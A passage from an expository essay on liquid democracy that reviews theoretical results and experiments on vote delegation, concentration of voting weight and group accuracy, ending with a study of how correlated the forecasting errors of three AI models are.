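Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that Caragiannis and Micha's results have little or no relevance to the real world. They first dispute Caragiannis and Micha's assumption that someone who is usually wrong would regard a competent person as misinformed, and would delegate to someone even more wrong who shares their view. They say people mostly delegate on the basis of trust and reputation, often long before they know what the question will be. They estimate that about 90 percent of delegations would be of this kind, but they extrapolated this figure from the Pirate Party's statistics, which don't record when or why people delegated.

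I find their account of trust plausible, but it doesn't rebut the theorem about local rules. The proof still works if followers with a competence of 1/2 delegate only to an expert who is better than they are, as in the example with 100 followers, so it doesn't require anyone to prefer an incompetent delegate.

Butterworth and Booth's second argument is stronger. The harmful examples depend on a nearly tied vote or on a few people holding much of the weight. They expect such structures to be rare parts of a much larger network, where a limit on each delegate's votes would let the jury theorem work. They add that liquid democracy only has to do better than the system it would replace, which is usually representative democracy rather than direct voting. The hardness result is therefore a weak objection to using it, since a group can be very accurate without the best possible delegations.

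But a limit on votes is a form of central control, so anyone who makes this defence partly concedes Kahng and colleagues' point about uncoordinated delegation. A limit also doesn't guarantee the right answer, though Butterworth and Booth sometimes suggest it does, because a thousand delegates with equal weights can still share a misleading source. Butterworth and Booth may well be right that harmful networks are rare, but they offer no measurements to support this and deliberately avoid rigorous mathematics.

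The impossibility theorem shows that no local rule can have a guarantee that covers every network. One bad network of each size breaks the guarantee, even if the rule improves accuracy in nearly all the others. Kahng and colleagues don't address how common the bad networks are, and leave the average case to future work. The theorem gives a group choosing a voting system a reason to check how votes are distributed, but the group can't use it to predict whether delegation will help.

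The size of the loss also depends on whether people err independently. If misleading evidence limited direct voting in the star to an accuracy of 0.90, delegating to the centre would lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points instead of 20. If the limit were below 0.80, the centre's own accuracy, delegation would make a large group more accurate.

Halpern and colleagues argue that the negative result depends heavily on its modeling assumptions. In their model, people may delegate to anyone, with some randomness, and several natural patterns of delegation both help and do no harm. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, keep the local rules but examine which network structures make them safe.

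## When delegation does improve the group's verdict

When people delegate to others who know more, the expected share of correct votes rises, but fewer people decide the outcome, so each of their mistakes affects it more. In a large star network, where everyone delegates to the person at the centre, the harm from concentrating votes outweighs the gain in competence. Other patterns of delegation can do much better, and a standard bound from probability theory shows how the two effects combine.

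### Weighing competence against concentration

Suppose that *n* people have a vote, that some of them delegate, and that those who vote err independently. A delegate with competence *p<sub>i</sub>* casts *w<sub>i</sub>* votes. Let *m* be the amount by which the expected number of correct votes exceeds half of all votes, and let *S* be the sum of the squared weights:

$$m = \sum_i w_i p_i - \frac{n}{2}, \qquad S = \sum_i w_i^2$$

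If *m* is positive, then

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2m^2}{S}\right)$$

Gilbert and colleagues derive this from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. More competent delegates raise *m*, and concentrating votes in fewer hands raises *S*. Ten people casting one vote each add 10 to *S*, while one person casting ten votes adds 100, because those ten votes are always right or wrong together.

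In a hypothetical group of 1,100 people, nearly all are right 60 percent of the time, and a few are right 70 percent of the time. The table compares direct voting with two ways of delegating to the more competent members. The result for direct voting is calculated as if everyone were right 60 percent of the time.

| Who votes | *m* | *S* | Upper bound on the chance of a wrong verdict | Actual chance |
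|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,100 people, at 0.6 | 110 | 1,100 | under one in a billion | under one in a billion |
| 11 delegates at 0.7, with 100 votes each | 220 | 110,000 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 100 delegates at 0.7, with 11 votes each | 220 | 12,100 | 0.0003 | 0.00002 |

Delegating to 11 people doubles *m* but multiplies *S* by a hundred, and the group's chance of being right falls from almost certain to 92 percent. With 100 delegates of the same competence, the loss practically disappears. The bound is only an upper limit on the chance of error, and with few delegates the actual chance can be far lower.

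When *k* delegates hold equal weights and each is right with probability ½ + *e*, the bound simplifies to exp(−2*ke*²). The size of the group doesn't matter, so a million people who delegate to the same 11 delegates are also right 92 percent of the time. If the delegates' edge over a coin toss doubles, a quarter as many voters give the same bound. For example, the bound is the same for 275 delegates who are each right with probability 0.7 as for 1,100 people who vote directly and are each right with probability 0.6. If the weights are unequal, the effective number of delegates, *n*²/*S*, replaces *k*.

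Even the best delegation could hardly have helped this group, because direct voting was already almost certain to succeed. A group that would do badly under direct voting has much more to gain. Suppose that 10,000 people are right 48 percent of the time on average, and that 1,000 of them are right 55 percent of the time. Under direct voting, about 4,800 votes are correct, and this number typically varies by only 50, so the majority is right on fewer than one in 10,000 questions. If the other 9,000 people delegate their votes evenly to these 1,000, each delegate casts ten votes and the group is right 99.9 percent of the time. Even if only 11 people, each right 55 percent of the time, held all the votes in equal shares, the group would be right 63 percent of the time, still far more often than under direct voting.

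### How people choose their delegates

In these examples, people spread their votes evenly over competent delegates, as if someone had coordinated them. In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) show that votes can also stay spread out when people choose delegates without coordinating. This is the published version of the paper in which Halpern and colleagues objected to relying on a central planner.

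In their model, each person's competence is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and anyone may delegate to anyone else. One function gives the probability that a person delegates, which may depend on their own competence. Another gives the relative chance that they choose each delegate, which may depend on both people's competence. Nobody needs to know how competent anyone is, because the functions only describe how competence happens to affect people's choices, for instance through reputation. If delegations form a loop, every vote caught in it counts as wrong.

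Berinsky and colleagues prove that delegation does no harm in large groups if it is almost certain that the largest weight grows more slowly than the group and that delegation raises the expected number of correct votes by at least a fixed share of the group's size.

To see why this is enough, suppose nobody in a group of a million holds more than 1,000 votes. *S* is then at most 1,000 times a million, so the number of correct votes typically varies by less than 16,000. If delegation raises the expected share of correct votes by five percentage points, it adds 50,000 correct votes on average. Delegation will therefore almost certainly produce more correct votes than direct voting, and so reach the right verdict whenever direct voting would have.

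This condition is much more lenient than the cap Kahng and colleagues needed. They had to allow for cases in which delegation hardly raises competence, while Berinsky and colleagues assume that it raises competence substantially.

If people's average competence is above one half, a large group is almost always right without delegation, so delegation can't improve its accuracy much. To find large gains, Berinsky and colleagues look for cases in which delegation raises the average from below one half to above it. If the largest voting weight any one person holds also grows slowly enough as the group grows, delegation takes a large group from almost always wrong to almost always right.

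They study three patterns of behavior. In the *upward* model, everyone delegates with the same probability, always to a random person more competent than they are. We can picture this as adding people to the group one at a time, from most to least competent. Each newcomer either keeps their vote or delegates it to someone already present, and a delegated vote goes to whoever votes at the end of that person's chain. The more votes a delegate holds, the more likely they are to receive the next one, because they also receive it if the newcomer picks anyone whose vote they already hold.

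Even so, the largest weight almost certainly stays below *n* raised to some power less than 1. How reassuring this is depends on how many people delegate. In a group of a million, the most competent person holds about 1,100 votes on average if half of the others delegate, but about 260,000 if 90 percent do. In the 90 percent case, that person's share of the votes shrinks slowly as the group grows, halving only when the group is a thousand times larger.

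In the *confidence-based* model, less competent people are more likely to delegate, and those who delegate choose their delegates at random. This improves the vote because the people who keep their votes are better informed than average. Suppose that half of a group of 10,000 are right 60 percent of the time and half are right 38 percent of the time. If a fifth of the stronger half and three-fifths of the weaker half delegate, two-thirds of the remaining voters come from the stronger half, which raises average competence from 49 to about 53 percent. The group is right about 2 percent of the time under direct voting and more than 99 percent of the time with delegation.

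In the *general continuous* model, everyone delegates with the same probability and may choose anyone, but prefers more competent people. The preference can be slight, and some votes go to delegates who know less than the people they represent. The preference must vary smoothly with competence and never exclude anyone completely, so the most competent person can be at most some fixed number of times as likely to be chosen as the least competent, however large the group is.

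Random choice keeps weights small because chains of delegation die out. If half of the people in a group delegate at random, each person receives half a direct delegation on average. Each of those delegators has in turn received half a delegation on average, and so on, so each voter ends up with an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 votes. Much larger weights are rare. The largest is typically a little under 20 in a group of a thousand and a little under 50 in a group of a million.

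A mild preference for competence makes some people more popular, but it doesn't increase the total number of delegations, so the chains still die out. Berinsky and colleagues prove that the largest weight any one person holds grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size, in both this model and the confidence-based one. The proof fails if everyone delegates, or if the preference becomes so strong in large groups that nearly everyone picks the same few people.

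Random delegation still reduces the effective number of voters. If a share *d* of the group delegates at random, *S* is about *n*/(1 − *d*)², so the effective number of voters is about (1 − *d*)²*n*. When half the group delegates, its verdict is about as reliable as that of a group a quarter its size in which everyone votes directly. When 90 percent delegate, the equivalent group is a hundredth the size. This loss hardly matters in a group of a million, but it can make a group of a few hundred less accurate unless competence rises enough to compensate.

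These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, which requires a rule to be safe in every network. Berinsky and colleagues study what is likely to happen when competences and delegations are random and nobody has to choose from only a few acquaintances. They can extend the results to social networks in which, unlike in a star, each person's acquaintances are a random sample of the group, as long as very large numbers of acquaintances are rare.

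They also assume that voters err independently, which they admit is unrealistic. *S* measures only the concentration in the official weights, so it misses errors that delegates share.

### Naming a second delegate

Gölz and colleagues' central system, which chooses among the delegates each person names, can reduce concentration further. In their model, people arrive one at a time and may delegate only to earlier arrivals. Votes accumulate as they do in the upward model, with order of arrival replacing competence.

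If each person who delegates names one earlier arrival at random, the largest number of votes held by any one delegate grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the group's size. If each names two, it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the logarithm of the group's size, so squaring the size adds only a constant amount to the limit on that number. The central system can achieve this with a simple rule: send each new vote to whichever of the two options currently leads to the delegate with fewer votes. In simulations, Gölz and colleagues found that most of the improvement comes from the second name, that further names add little, and that the method still helps when only some people offer two.

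They prefer this approach to a cap because people can evade a cap. Someone whose favorite delegate has reached the cap can ask how that delegate will vote and cast the same vote in person. Such copying would also make concentration harder to detect. A delegate with 10 official votes and 90 people who copy their ballot has as much influence as one with 100 official votes, but the delegate and the copiers together add only 190 to *S* instead of 10,000.

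### Networks in which local delegation is safe

Chatterjee and colleagues use the setting of the impossibility theorem, with its approval margin *α*, to study which networks make local delegation safe. The table lists the kinds of network for which they found rules that do no harm as the group grows.

| Network | Who delegates | What keeps votes spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows everyone | People who approve of at least a set number of others | Each vote goes to a random one of many approved people |
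| Everyone knows the same number of randomly chosen people | People who approve of a large enough share of their acquaintances | Different people have different acquaintances to choose from |
| Nobody knows more than a few people | Anyone who approves of an acquaintance | Few people's votes can reach any one delegate |
| Everyone knows many people | People who approve of at least two-thirds of their acquaintances | Nobody depends on a small number of possible delegates |

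The results for the last two kinds also require everyone's competence to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1.

In the safe networks, no one is much better connected than everyone else. An expert whom everyone knows is not necessarily a problem, because when everyone knows everyone, people also know many others worth delegating to. In the star, people on the rim have no one but the centre to delegate to.

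These networks also allow large gains. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and people's average competence is 0.46. Each delegated vote becomes at least 0.1 more likely to be right, so if half the people delegate, the expected share of correct votes rises to at least 0.51. In a large network where everyone knows everyone, the group then goes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. Chatterjee and colleagues call this *strong positive gain* because it holds in every network of the given kind where enough people delegate and average competence is close enough to one half.

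Their proofs that delegation does no harm use two general conditions, one of which limits how many people delegate. If all competences stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, delegation does no harm in any network, including a star, as long as the number of delegated votes grows no faster than the group's size raised to a fixed power below one half. In a group of a million whose members are each right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, the number of correct direct votes typically varies by 300 to 500. If 20 people delegate, they can lower that number by at most 20, which turns a right verdict into a wrong one less than 3 percent of the time, even when the vote is expected to be very close. For the same reason, so few delegations can hardly improve the verdict either.

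The other condition limits the largest weight, *w*. In any network, the number of correct votes then almost always stays within roughly √(*nw*) of its expected value. But delegation can do harm even when weights are small, as in the earlier example in which two people decided the outcome though nobody held more than two votes. The proofs therefore also use other facts, such as the gain of at least *α* in competence from each delegated vote.

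Chatterjee and colleagues describe both conditions as ways of preserving variance in the outcome. This fits the limit on how many people delegate, which works because the natural variation in a direct vote makes it unlikely that a few votes will decide it. But it is misleading for the limit on weight, which works by keeping variance low. When the rim of a 101-person star delegates to the centre, the expected number of correct votes rises from 67 to 81, but the group becomes less accurate because the typical variation rises from 5 to 40.

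Some of the guarantees cover only very sparse networks. Each step in a chain of delegations raises competence by at least a margin *α*, so when *α* is 0.2, no chain can have more than five steps. Short chains and few acquaintances per person together limit how many votes can reach any one delegate. To keep that number low enough, the proof requires everyone in a group of *n* people to have fewer than about *n*<sup>*α*/2</sup> acquaintances. With a million people and a margin of 0.2, that means no more than three each. Delegation may well be safe in denser networks of this kind, but this theorem doesn't cover them.

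Real social networks often include a few people with very many contacts. Chatterjee and colleagues leave open whether such networks meet their conditions, and suggest testing this on real networks and on random models of them.

### When a delegate's reliability depends on later news

Gilbert and colleagues model people who delegate before a public report appears, as members of an online organization might before an auditor publishes a security report. A single competence per person is not enough here, so they give each person two, one for when the report is accurate and one for when it is misleading. In the model, people err independently within each case.

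Suppose a report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. One person is always right after an accurate report but right only 40 percent of the time after a misleading one, for an average of 70 percent. Everyone else is right 60 percent of the time in both cases. A large group that votes directly is almost certain to be right either way. If everyone delegates to the person with the best average, the group is right 70 percent of the time overall, but only 40 percent after a misleading report.

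This example combines two problems: votes are concentrated in one delegate, and an average hides how that delegate's competence changes. Concentration alone explains the overall loss, because a delegate who was right 70 percent of the time in both cases would also have lowered the group's accuracy to 70 percent. To see the problem with averages, suppose instead that 1,000 people in a group of 10,000 have the changeable competence, and that the other 9,000 spread their votes evenly over them. After an accurate report, all the delegates are right. After a misleading one, only about 40 percent of them are, so the group is almost certainly wrong. The group is now right only half the time, compared with 70 percent if one such person had held all the votes.

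The bound has to hold in each case separately, because the delegates' errors are independent only within each case. Applying it to the delegates' average competence gives *m* = 2,000 and *S* = 100,000, which falsely implies that the group is practically never wrong. After a misleading report, *m* is −1,000, and spreading votes over more delegates makes the wrong verdict more certain.

Choosing delegates by average competence can also rule out delegations that would help, as in the earlier example where changeable people delegated to steadier ones who were worse on average. Applying the bound to each case separately shows why the group gained. Direct voting gives *m* = −0.05*n* after a misleading report. When each changeable person delegates to a different steady one, *m* becomes 0.1*n* in both cases and *S* only doubles, from *n* to 2*n*. With 1,000 people, the bound then puts the chance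 of error below one in 20,000.

Gilbert and colleagues propose a cautious rule under which people delegate only to someone who is better by a set margin in both cases. Nobody in the first example would then delegate to the changeable person, who is right 40 percent of the time after a misleading report, when everyone else is right 60 percent of the time. A guarantee proved for people with a single competence also holds in each case, provided it still holds when people choose from only some of the acquaintances they approve of.

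Under this rule, people may find nobody to delegate to. The rule works well if the same people are better informed whatever the report says, as a technical expert might be, but it allows little delegation if different people are better informed depending on whether the report is accurate or misleading. It becomes stricter still with more than two cases to consider.

A looser rule lets people accept a small loss in one case for a larger gain in the other. Suppose someone who is right 60 percent of the time, whether a report is accurate or misleading, knows two possible delegates. One is right 80 percent of the time after an accurate report and 50 percent after a misleading one, and the other is the reverse. The cautious rule forbids delegating to either. Under the looser rule, the person tosses a coin to choose between them, which gives an expected competence of 65 percent in each case. If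 many people do this, about half of the votes go to each kind of delegate, so neither kind of report makes most of the votes unreliable. If they all chose the first kind, the group would do no better than chance after a misleading report. The group must therefore still prevent votes from concentrating on a few delegates.

Another rule has people exchange information with their acquaintances over several rounds before delegating. They look for chains in which clear gains are at least as common as small losses in each case, so that the delegate at the end is better in both. A person can then reach a good delegate through an acquaintance who is no better than they are. This takes many rounds of communication, and Gilbert and colleagues' formula allows 21 if a gain must be at least 0.2 and a loss at most 0.1. The rule must also limit how many people can delegate directly to any one person, to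 keep weights small.

None of these rules would permit the helpful delegations from changeable people to steady ones, because changeable people are always right after an accurate report and no delegate can do better in that case. The rules protect against the harm that relying on averages can cause, but, like averages, they miss some of the benefits of delegation.

All three rules also require people to know who is better informed in each case. Gilbert and colleagues assume that something like a reputation or certification system supplies this knowledge, but don't specify how. An ordinary track record combines both cases, so it shows only average accuracy. To separate them, someone would have to sort past questions by whether the public information turned out to be accurate. If misleading reports are rare, even a delegate with a long record may have faced only a few.

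## What people do when they can choose whom to follow

Delegation helps a group only if people don't delegate too much and their votes tend to go to those who know more. Several experiments have measured both, mostly using questions with known answers. In the most tightly controlled one, people delegated two to three times as often as was best for the group, even though they knew exactly how well informed they were.

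### When a weak vote is worth keeping

The best amount of delegation can be surprisingly small. Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, describe a group of 15 that includes three experts, who are each right 70 percent of the time. The other twelve are each right between 50 and 70 percent of the time and know their own accuracy. Someone who is right 55 percent of the time should still vote instead of delegating to an expert.

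A group of five with one expert who is right 70 percent of the time shows why. Suppose a member who is right 55 percent of the time disagrees with the expert, and the other non-experts who vote are right 62 percent of the time on average. Whether the member should delegate depends on what the other three non-experts do.

| Other non-experts who delegate | When the member's delegating changes the verdict | How often the expert is right in those cases |
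|---|---|---|
| None | Two of the other three also disagree with the expert | 54% |
| One | Both of the remaining two also disagree with the expert | 42% |
| Two or three | Never, because the expert already has a majority | |

Delegating improves the verdict if nobody else delegates and worsens it if exactly one other person does, but the member can't tell which is the case. When the others delegate at the best rate, the two effects balance for someone who is right 54.3 percent of the time, so a member who is right 55 percent of the time should vote. In a larger group, the member's vote matters only when others have also voted against the expert, and their disagreement is evidence that the expert is wrong. Comparing the member's 55 percent with the expert's 70 percent would therefore be the right test only if the two of them made up the whole group.

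In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, a later version of the same study, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) calculate the best cutoff for two kinds of group. Non-experts below it should delegate, and those above it should vote.

| Group | Best cutoff | Non-experts who should delegate | Accuracy, direct voting | Accuracy, best delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | 54.3% | 22% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
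| 15 people, 3 experts | 53.2% | 16% | 83.2% | 84.3% |

Even perfect use of delegation adds only about a percentage point to the group's accuracy. In the group of 15, the largest possible loss from delegating too much is more than six times the largest possible gain.

Mooers and colleagues prove that some delegation can always improve on direct voting in groups like these of any size, as long as there are at least two non-experts. Their proof uses McLennan's theorem that the best combination of voting strategies is an equilibrium. Everyone voting directly can't be an equilibrium here, because a person whose information is barely better than a coin toss would improve the group's accuracy by delegating. The best combination must therefore include some delegation.

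Abstention can bring a similar benefit without concentrating votes. Suppose one person in a group of five is right 70 percent of the time, two are right 65 percent of the time and two are right 52 percent of the time. If everyone votes, the group is right 69.9 percent of the time. If the two weakest members delegate to the strongest, that person holds three of the five votes and decides alone, so the group is right 70 percent of the time. If they abstain instead, accuracy rises to 74.1 percent, because the votes of all three better-informed members then carry more weight.

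Mooers and colleagues found cases in which any amount of abstention makes the group less accurate than direct voting. Delegation has slightly more potential than abstention to improve accuracy in their group of five, but less in their group of 15.

### Delegating to known experts

Mooers and colleagues tested these predictions with 300 people in two versions of an experiment. The 150 participants in the first version, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, took part over Zoom in 2021. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. It then sent each person a message naming a color and told them how likely the message was to be right. Experts' messages were right 70 percent of the time. In some rounds, non-experts could vote or hand their vote to a randomly chosen expert, and in others they could vote or abstain. Everyone played 40 rounds and saw the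 result after each.

People delegated two to three times as often as the best strategy required, but abstained about as often as they should have. In the first version, the average cutoff for delegating was 60.4 percent in groups of five and 61.4 percent in groups of 15, well above the best cutoffs of 54.3 and 53.2 percent. Even people whose messages were at least 65 percent reliable delegated 37 percent of the time in groups of five and 27 percent in groups of 15, but they abstained only 9 and 13 percent of the time.

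Delegation led to fewer correct verdicts than direct voting in three of four comparisons, while abstention did at least as well as direct voting in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant. Some of delegation's shortfall was also due to chance, because in the first version's groups of five, the experts' messages were right only 66.7 percent of the time and the non-experts' messages were right more often than expected.

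The differences are hard to detect because the voting rules usually produce the same decision. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated 100,000 repetitions of the experiment by drawing participants at random from their data, and looked only at decisions where the rules gave different results. Direct voting beat delegation in 70 percent of the repetitions with groups of five and in 67 percent of those with groups of 15. It beat abstention in 44 percent of the repetitions with groups of five and 31 percent of those with groups of 15.

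Direct voting did better than delegation, by any margin, in more than two-thirds of the repetitions. In their introduction, they describe this figure as the share of disagreements in which direct voting was correct. For groups of five, the most likely value of that share was 54 percent, compared with 46 percent for delegation. The two rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so delegation lowered the group's accuracy by about two percentage points.

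Groups that could abstain also did less well than they could have, but for a different reason. About 10 percent of all votes went against the voter's own message, mostly when the message was barely better than chance. A voter whose message is 55 percent reliable does best to follow it every time, but may think it sensible to vote against it almost half the time. People voted more often when the alternative was abstention, so they also made this mistake more often.

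### Judging moving dots

Exact percentages may encourage people to delegate, because they make the gap between 55 and 70 obvious. In a second experiment, Mooers and colleagues gave 550 people recruited online a task in which nobody knew these figures. Each person saw 300 dots for one second. Most moved at random, but 3 or 5 percent moved together to the left or the right, and the person had to judge which. Depending on the version of the task, people could then either vote or delegate, or either vote or abstain. Each delegated vote went to a randomly chosen expert, and the experts were the fifth of the group who had been most accurate over the previous 40 tasks.

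In groups of five and 15, people were right 59 percent of the time on average, with experts at 63 percent and non-experts at 58 percent. In a group of 125, which had a harder version of the task, experts were right 59 percent of the time and non-experts 55.5 percent. About one person in ten did worse than chance over 120 tasks, which should have left more room for delegation to help.

Campbell and colleagues found that non-experts delegated about half of their votes in groups of every size, while people abstained between a quarter and a third of the time. Direct voting again produced the most correct verdicts. In simulated repetitions, it beat delegation 87 percent of the time in groups of five, 97 percent in groups of 15 and 95 percent in the group of 125. It beat abstention 58, 69 and 48 percent of the time, respectively.

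The experts' small advantage explains much of this. If half of the 100 non-experts in the largest group each delegate to a random one of its 25 experts, the average vote becomes only 1.4 percentage points more likely to be right, but the effective number of voters falls from 125 to about 48. If voters' errors are independent, the group's accuracy would fall from about 92 to 86 percent.

People misjudged the experts more than they misjudged themselves. Asked afterward, participants in the smaller groups estimated their own accuracy at 58 percent on average, close to the actual 59 percent, but they estimated the experts' accuracy at 71 percent when it was 63. In the largest group, they estimated 70 percent for experts who were right 59 percent of the time. The experimenters had correctly identified the better-informed people for them, but participants thought the gap in accuracy was roughly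 three or four times as large as it was. Those who thought the gap was largest were also the most likely to hand over their votes, whereas a person's actual accuracy hardly predicted whether they would.

These beliefs don't explain why delegation was so much more common than abstention, because the difference remained among people with similar beliefs. Mooers and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is correlation neglect, which here means treating an expert's several votes as separate opinions. The other is what they call "equilibrium neglect", where people compare themselves with the expert and forget what everyone else is doing. People naturally think about who will vote instead when they consider abstaining, but not when they consider delegating. Both explanations are plausible, though neither experiment tested them directly.

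### Delegating to people one knows

Berinsky and colleagues got more encouraging results from groups whose members already knew each other. They ran six experiments in settings such as classrooms and company workshops, with 14 to 50 people in each and 168 in total. Early results from the project appeared in 2022 as *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, with Manon Revel as first author. Each topic, such as recognizing landmarks or predicting soccer results, had eight yes-or-no questions. Participants saw only a description of the topic before deciding whether to answer the questions themselves or delegate all eight to another participant of their choice. At the end, they also answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegation with direct voting by the same people.

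Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, or 46 percent of the time, about as often as in the moving-dots experiment. The rate ranged from 22 to 80 percent, depending on the topic. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation made the group more likely to find the right answer overall, but Mooers and colleagues point out that the improvement was not statistically significant.

Less competent people were somewhat more likely to delegate. According to the curve Berinsky and colleagues fitted to their data, someone who is right 43 percent of the time delegates about 61 percent of the time, and someone who is right 88 percent of the time delegates 36 percent. If people had chosen their delegates at random, this tendency alone would have raised the average competence behind each vote from about 67 to 69 percent. People also preferred more competent delegates, which should have raised it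 further, but the rank correlation between competence and the chance of being chosen was only 0.17.

People could tell who was better informed, though not very reliably. That may have been enough for delegation to help, because the differences in competence were large. About a sixth of the estimates of competence were around 43 percent and another sixth around 88 percent, whereas the experts in the moving-dots task were only about five points better than everyone else. Someone who knows which colleague follows soccer can gain far more by delegating than someone who delegates to a stranger who is slightly better at judging moving dots.

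The votes also stayed more spread out, because people could choose anyone in the room instead of a few designated experts. Only about 5 percent of those who voted received five or more delegations. Berinsky and colleagues found no sign of concentrated power in 31 of 32 cases, though in one experiment more than half of the votes went to a single person. The number of people who together controlled half the votes was typically about the square root of the group's size, or about seven in a group of 50.

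The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. Berinsky and colleagues' participants also earned nothing for correct answers and could not abstain. Abstention might have brought much of the same improvement, since the people who kept their votes were better informed than average.

### Parties and blockchain organizations

Outside experiments, votes can become highly concentrated. The German Pirate Party adopted an online platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010, and so many members delegated their votes to one linguistics professor that *Der Spiegel* compared his vote to a decree. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) studied the platform's "super-voters", the members who held unusually many votes.

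Kling and colleagues found that the super-voters, though very powerful in theory, didn't fully use their power to change outcomes and often voted with the majority for proposals. The researchers call this a stabilizing effect and propose new measures of power that take account of how people actually vote. The usual measures count how often a voter could decide the outcome across all possible combinations of the other members' votes. They can overstate a super-voter's effect if most members would have voted the same way anyway.

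This doesn't show that concentration was harmless. Ordinary members may have followed the super-voters' lead, in which case the super-voters agreed with a majority they had helped to create. Agreement with the majority is also weak evidence of accuracy, especially since many party proposals have no checkable answer.

Liquid democracy has spread further among decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which decide by votes recorded on a blockchain. Some control billions of dollars. Members usually get votes in proportion to the tokens they own, so power can be very unequal even before anyone delegates. In 2024, Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki published a study of 250,000 votes on 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs, figures also cited in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025). They found that members had delegated only about 17 percent of the available voting power, and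 that delegates voted about a third of the time.

If delegates with many votes were no more active than the others, delegates would have cast only about 6 percent of all voting power on a typical proposal. The rest of the delegated power would have gone unused, which has the same effect as abstention, though the people who delegated it may have believed someone was voting for them. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, published by a16z crypto, an investor in blockchain companies, Hall concludes that liquid democracy has potential but needs the right infrastructure, incentives and culture.

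People in these organizations seem to delegate too little, the opposite of the problem in the experiments, where half the votes were delegated and every delegate voted. But the field data don't include correct answers to compare the votes with, so they can't show whether people delegated too little. Delegating is also harder for token holders, who have to find a delegate and check whether that person votes. In the experiments, it took one click, and the experts had to vote.

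### Following others without delegating

People can give one source much of the influence over a group's decision even when everyone casts their own vote. In 2017, Kohei Kawamura and Vasileios Vlaseros published an experiment in which each committee member received private information and heard the same expert opinion, which was more accurate than any one member's information. Most members followed the expert, so the majority verdict left out much of their private information. The loss was largest in large committees, as the models of partial copying predict.

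In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about subjects such as geography and crime. The students worked in groups of 12 and gave five numerical estimates for each question. Between rounds, some groups saw the average estimate, some saw every estimate and some saw neither. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

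Convergence can still help individuals, as a simple identity shows:

$$\text{average squared error of individuals} = \text{squared error of the group's mean} + \text{variance of the estimates}$$

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 60, 120 and 150. Their mean is 110. If each moves halfway toward the mean, the guesses become 85, 115 and 130. The mean is still 110, but the average squared error falls from 1,500 to 450. In a 2011 re-analysis of the Zurich data, Simon Farrell likewise showed that seeing others' estimates had made individual students more accurate.

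An outsider may still be worse off. If the three people move nine-tenths of the way toward the mean, they guess 105, 111 and 114. The truth is now outside the range of their guesses, and their close agreement makes the wrong figure look well supported. Lorenz and colleagues also found that the range of guesses narrowed.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested whether the pattern of influence affects a group's accuracy. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. In some groups, everyone had the same small number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' estimates. In others, one person at the center was connected to everyone else. In the rest, members had no contact with one another. Everyone gave a first estimate and then revised it twice.

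When everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate. Less accurate people revised their answers more, so the better-informed pulled the average toward the truth. This gave competent people more weight without anyone having to identify them or delegate to them. It depends on people having some sense of how much they know, and the dots experiment suggests they don't always act on that sense.

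In the centralized groups, the average moved toward the central person's estimate, whether or not this brought it closer to the truth. If the truth is 100 and the group's average is 110, a central person who guesses 90 will at first improve the average, but one who guesses 130 will make it worse. Chance determined who was at the center, so the experiment measures the effect of concentrated influence separately from people's skill in choosing whom to follow.

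However, equal influence isn't always better. In 2022, Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues re-analyzed four sets of experimental data with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a centralized network depends on how the first estimates are distributed. If the truth is 100, nine people guess 80 and one guesses 1,000, the average is 172, and nine of the ten guesses are closer to the truth than the average is. When a few wild guesses distort the average, following one person can make the group more accurate, even if that person isn't an expert.

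## How far different AI systems make the same mistakes

People who worry about copying one AI system's errors could consult several systems instead. In the earlier example of a crowd whose members each follow an adviser half the time, splitting the followers among seven independent advisers raised accuracy from 0.80 to above 0.99. Seven AI systems would probably not do as well, because systems from different companies make many of the same mistakes. This overlap is harder to measure than it looks, and some of the most striking figures exaggerate it.

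### Three systems forecasting the same events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions had already been settled between 2019 and 2025. For each one, each model received some background and gave a single probability.

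Spiro measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Claude scored 0.161, Gemini 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183, while the Metaculus community scored 0.084. Unlike a single model's forecast, each community forecast combined the views of at least 20 people, who may also have seen news that the models lacked.

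To see whether the models went wrong together, Spiro subtracted the outcome from each forecast and correlated these signed errors. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. By the usual formula for an effective number, three forecasters with an average correlation of 0.77 are worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3.)

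Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three got right with extreme confidence. The average correlation hardly changed, at 0.78.

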